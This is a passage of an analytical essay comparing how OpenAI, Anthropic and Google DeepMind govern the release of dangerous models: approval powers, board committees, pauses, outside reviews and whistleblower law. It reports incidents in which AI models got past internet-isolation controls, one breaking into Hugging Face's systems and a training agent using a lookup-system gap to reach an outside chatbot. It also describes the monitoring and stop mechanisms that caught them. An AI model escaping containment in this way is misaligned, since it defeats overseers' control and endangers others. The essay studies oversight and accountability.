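Any employee can report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold very sensitive information. An engineer could ask for these to find out whether the 3% figure had reached the people who approved the launch.

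OpenAI also reorganised its safety staff, closing its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The team's six or seven members helped staff and the public understand the company's mission. The team had no power over releases, so closing it removed no formal check. The closure may have left uneasy engineers with fewer colleagues to talk to, which MacIntyre would consider a loss.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. It said that its research leaders for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In both accounts, different people now look after different dangers. Having a single head of safety makes it harder for each of them to assume that somebody else is considering all the dangers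 together, but the framework gives the head of safety no veto.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the table

Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks creates a role closer to what the engineers in the 3% case need. The "responsible scaling officer", as the role is called, has to make sure the company follows the policy. Under the 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether the safeguards were good enough for a model that had crossed a danger threshold. Staff could report breaches anonymously to the officer, or to a board member if the report concerned the officer.

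Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, took over the post in 2024. He has the standing to argue with the chief executive, which a junior safety officer would lack. But he also owns part of the company and helps lead its research, so he has reasons to want a launch to go ahead. By contrast, the US Navy would not let the person running a submarine programme also certify the submarine.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level, and the "appropriate corporate governance body" decides whether the case is adequate. The February 2025 version gave the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council as examples of such bodies. The company has said publicly who leads these councils, but the framework doesn't specify whose vote settles a disagreement or whether a single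 member can stop a release.

Calling a release "experimental" has already allowed Google to postpone some of its obligations. In March 2025 the company gave that explanation for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. It published a card about three weeks later. Google said it had done the tests, which may be true, but outsiders could not check this during those weeks, when people were already using the model.

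The table shows how the three companies' published rules divide authority over models with dangerous capabilities. The entries for Anthropic's decision-makers and staff reports come from its 2025 policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety teams; outside reviewers for some risk reports | Safety and responsibility councils |
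| Who approves a release | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | "Appropriate corporate governance body" |
| Who can overrule them | Board; its safety committee can halt a release | Board | Not specified in the framework |
| What staff can do | Report breaches; request test summaries | Report breaches anonymously | Use Google's general reporting channels |
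| Is there a named person, other than the chief executive, with the duty and power to refuse? | No, though a board committee has the power | Yes on paper, but the person is a senior executive | No |

These rules mostly concern releases. None of the three companies has published a rule that lets an ordinary engineer stop a training run over the chief executive's objections.

### OpenAI's training pauses

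In 2026, OpenAI paused one form of training on its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. In July of that year, during a test of their hacking skills, its models had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites this incident and early evidence about a coming model, Astra, as reasons for concern. OpenAI also moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

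On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, which the company has since released, was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI sensibly wrote that rule in 2025, before Astra had a launch date to defend. But the company decides which safeguards are adequate, so it can end the halt whenever it is satisfied.

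The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the cause was an AI agent in training that found a gap in a system for looking up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Someone stopped the job after two and a half hours.

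OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have saved very little time in September, when most of the delay came after a person had started looking. A new automatic stop should help more. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops without anyone having to decide whether the danger justifies losing a day's work, or find out whose decision it is.

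OpenAI's leaders agreed to both pauses. So the pauses show that the company will accept some delay and expense for safety, but not that anyone there could impose a delay if the chief executive objected.

### Reviews before each stage

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages for a model: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Any employee can propose that the company make an incident public, and the advisory group settles disagreements over these proposals.

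Early review helps because commercial pressure tends to grow as a launch approaches. If the engineers in the 3% case had tested the safeguard before staff began using the chatbot, the company might not yet have promised customers a date. Repairing the safeguard would have cost less, and the executive would have had less reason to call the matter commercial.

OpenAI also wants to use safety cases, which put the burden of proving safety on the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But the paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offers only early guidelines. The Nimrod accident showed that a safety case is only as good as the people who check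 it. It would help if OpenAI named the person who must reject a weak one.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had a much firmer rule until it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic had committed to pausing if a model reached a level before the protections were ready.

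Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. An executive told TIME more bluntly, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME also reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

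This makes the company's competitive position part of the safety test. Under the old policy, a safety officer could refuse by pointing out that a model had crossed a threshold and the protections weren't ready. Now the officer may also have to argue that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, and other executives will claim to know more about the market. If they persuade the officer that a rival is level with Anthropic, the officer loses the strongest reason to refuse, even though the model is just as dangerous.

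OpenAI has a narrower exception. It may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only when doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more careful than the competitor. These conditions make it harder to use competition as a general excuse.

Even if the race argument justifies dropping the pledge, Anthropic's leaders knew the company had competitors when they made the pledge in 2023. They could have included an exception then, but people would have trusted the pledge less.

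One critic recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees told him that the policy bound the company to pause. Employees who believed this had a reason to worry less about their own work, because they expected the company to stop it if it became too dangerous. In effect, they could hand off responsibility to a policy that their leaders could later change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced fixed requirements with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry. The risk reports are valuable because the company must explain its reasoning in them and, in some cases, submit it to outside reviewers. A report can make a bad decision embarrassing for the company, but someone still needs the authority to prevent that decision.

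### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked one of these reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

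If a model is safe because it is weak, a more capable next release could be dangerous even if the company follows the same procedure. An executive who says "the last report found low risk" would be leaving out the reason for that finding.

METR's review was a limited check. Its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they published in October, about three months after the date the report applied to. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, though a company that expected a much worse verdict might have acted differently.

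METR had far more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised this threshold since its previous report. The company sets the threshold, can change it, and decides whether a model has crossed it, so an outside reviewer can disagree publicly but can't make the company act.

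OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three other organisations that will examine its models and safeguards on site. The programme includes discussions with employees, so an engineer could tell someone outside the company about a figure that managers have ignored. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

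### OpenAI's board and safety committee

Board members have the clearest right to overrule a chief executive. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained several promises about safety. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company that runs the business. A safety and security committee of the Foundation's board can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

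The directors of the business must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. This nearly prohibits them from calling such decisions commercial. However, the rule applies only once directors recognise that a question concerns safety or security. GM's engineers had classed the ignition switch fault as an inconvenience, so a rule about safety decisions would not have covered it.

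The committee's chair in 2025 was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who did not sit on the board of the business. He was therefore outside the commercial chain of command, but he shared the power to block a release. He declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever blocked one. No public record shows that it has. The committee may never have needed to, may have got changes made quietly, or may not challenge the company's executives.

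A committee can stop a release only if it knows about the problem in time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter. The current rules give the committee a right to information, but they don't require its approval for every release. In the 3% case, it would probably hear about the safeguard only if the advisory group or an employee thought the figure was important enough to pass on.

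The formal power of OpenAI's board may also not be enough to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom expected to sell shares at a high price, threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Although the dispute wasn't about stopping a particular release, a committee that wanted to block a valuable product would have to consider whether the staff would support that decision.

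### Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who own no shares in the company, can appoint a majority of its board but don't approve releases. If they thought the chief executive was reckless, they could appoint directors who would replace him, but that would take much longer than stopping a launch.

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This may have been a sensible precaution against trustees who behaved badly, but it lets the people with the largest financial interest weaken the check on themselves.

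Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. After the first day of trading, the Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion. Shortly before the listing, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company's unusual governance in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* but still considered its safety culture inadequate. The listing doesn't give anyone a new veto over releases. It probably affects release decisions mainly by making the financial cost of a delay visible to shareholders. If news of a two-week postponement moved the share price by 1%, the company's value would change by about $17.5 billion.

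Listing also gives outsiders more ways to hold the company to account. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors have to balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. To sue over that balance, shareholders must own at least 2% of an unlisted company, which at Anthropic's first-day value would be $35 billion. In a listed company, they need only $2 million in shares. A pension fund could therefore argue in court that the directors had neglected safety. However, another shareholder could argue that they had neglected profit, and courts rarely second-guess directors who acted in good faith.

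The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that it had tested a safeguard thoroughly, an engineer who knew it hadn't could report both the misleading statement and the risk to public safety.

Google DeepMind has no comparable trust or foundation. It spent years negotiating with Google for more independence, partly because its founders did not want one company to control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal.

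### Legal protection for staff who report risks

An engineer who can't stop a release may still be able to report concerns to someone who can. The table compares the main laws and the proposed federal bill.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has protection | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law |
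| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No special protection for AI staff; the state's general whistleblower law applies | Under the general law, breaches of law and substantial dangers to public safety |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Linked since 2 August 2026 | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Proposed in May 2025; not law | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, and failures to deal with substantial dangers |

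SB 53 is the most important of these for now, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. It forbids the largest developers from punishing covered employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports on to officers and directors at least every quarter. This makes it harder for a manager to hold back a report, but the directors might not see it until weeks after a launch.

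The law's protection is narrow. A tester who works on the safeguard in the 3% case is probably covered, but a colleague who trains the model may not be, and contractors aren't. The danger also has to be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This part of the law might not cover an engineer who expects the chatbot to help someone shut down one hospital, even if she is right. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed the company was breaking another law.

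SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so employees can sometimes report a company for breaking a promise it made voluntarily. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without protections that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The wording was ambiguous enough to make the reply plausible. Companies can also withdraw a promise by changing their frameworks, as long as they publish the change and their reasons.

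The European protection covers more people but fewer complaints. Contractors and former employees can use it, which matters at companies where people often speak only after leaving. But their complaint has to be about a breach of the AI Act, and launching a product that worries its engineers isn't necessarily one. Much of the work at the leading American companies also takes place outside Europe.

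The federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with support from both parties would fill the largest gap by protecting people who report a substantial danger even if the company has broken no law. Employers could not make staff sign away this right. A different federal law could leave staff worse off if it overrode state AI laws without replacing their protections. Mowshowitz criticised a leaked Anthropic proposal partly because it would have displaced so much state law.

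No one at the three companies is publicly known to have relied on SB 53's whistleblower protection. The law is less than a year old, and anonymous reports wouldn't normally become public. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual figures on reports made by covered employees. A low number will be hard to interpret, because staff may have had little to report, may not have known they were covered, or may have doubted that reporting would help. The attorney general could learn more by also asking the companies how many reports their internal channels received, how many concerned an upcoming release, and how often the release changed as a result.
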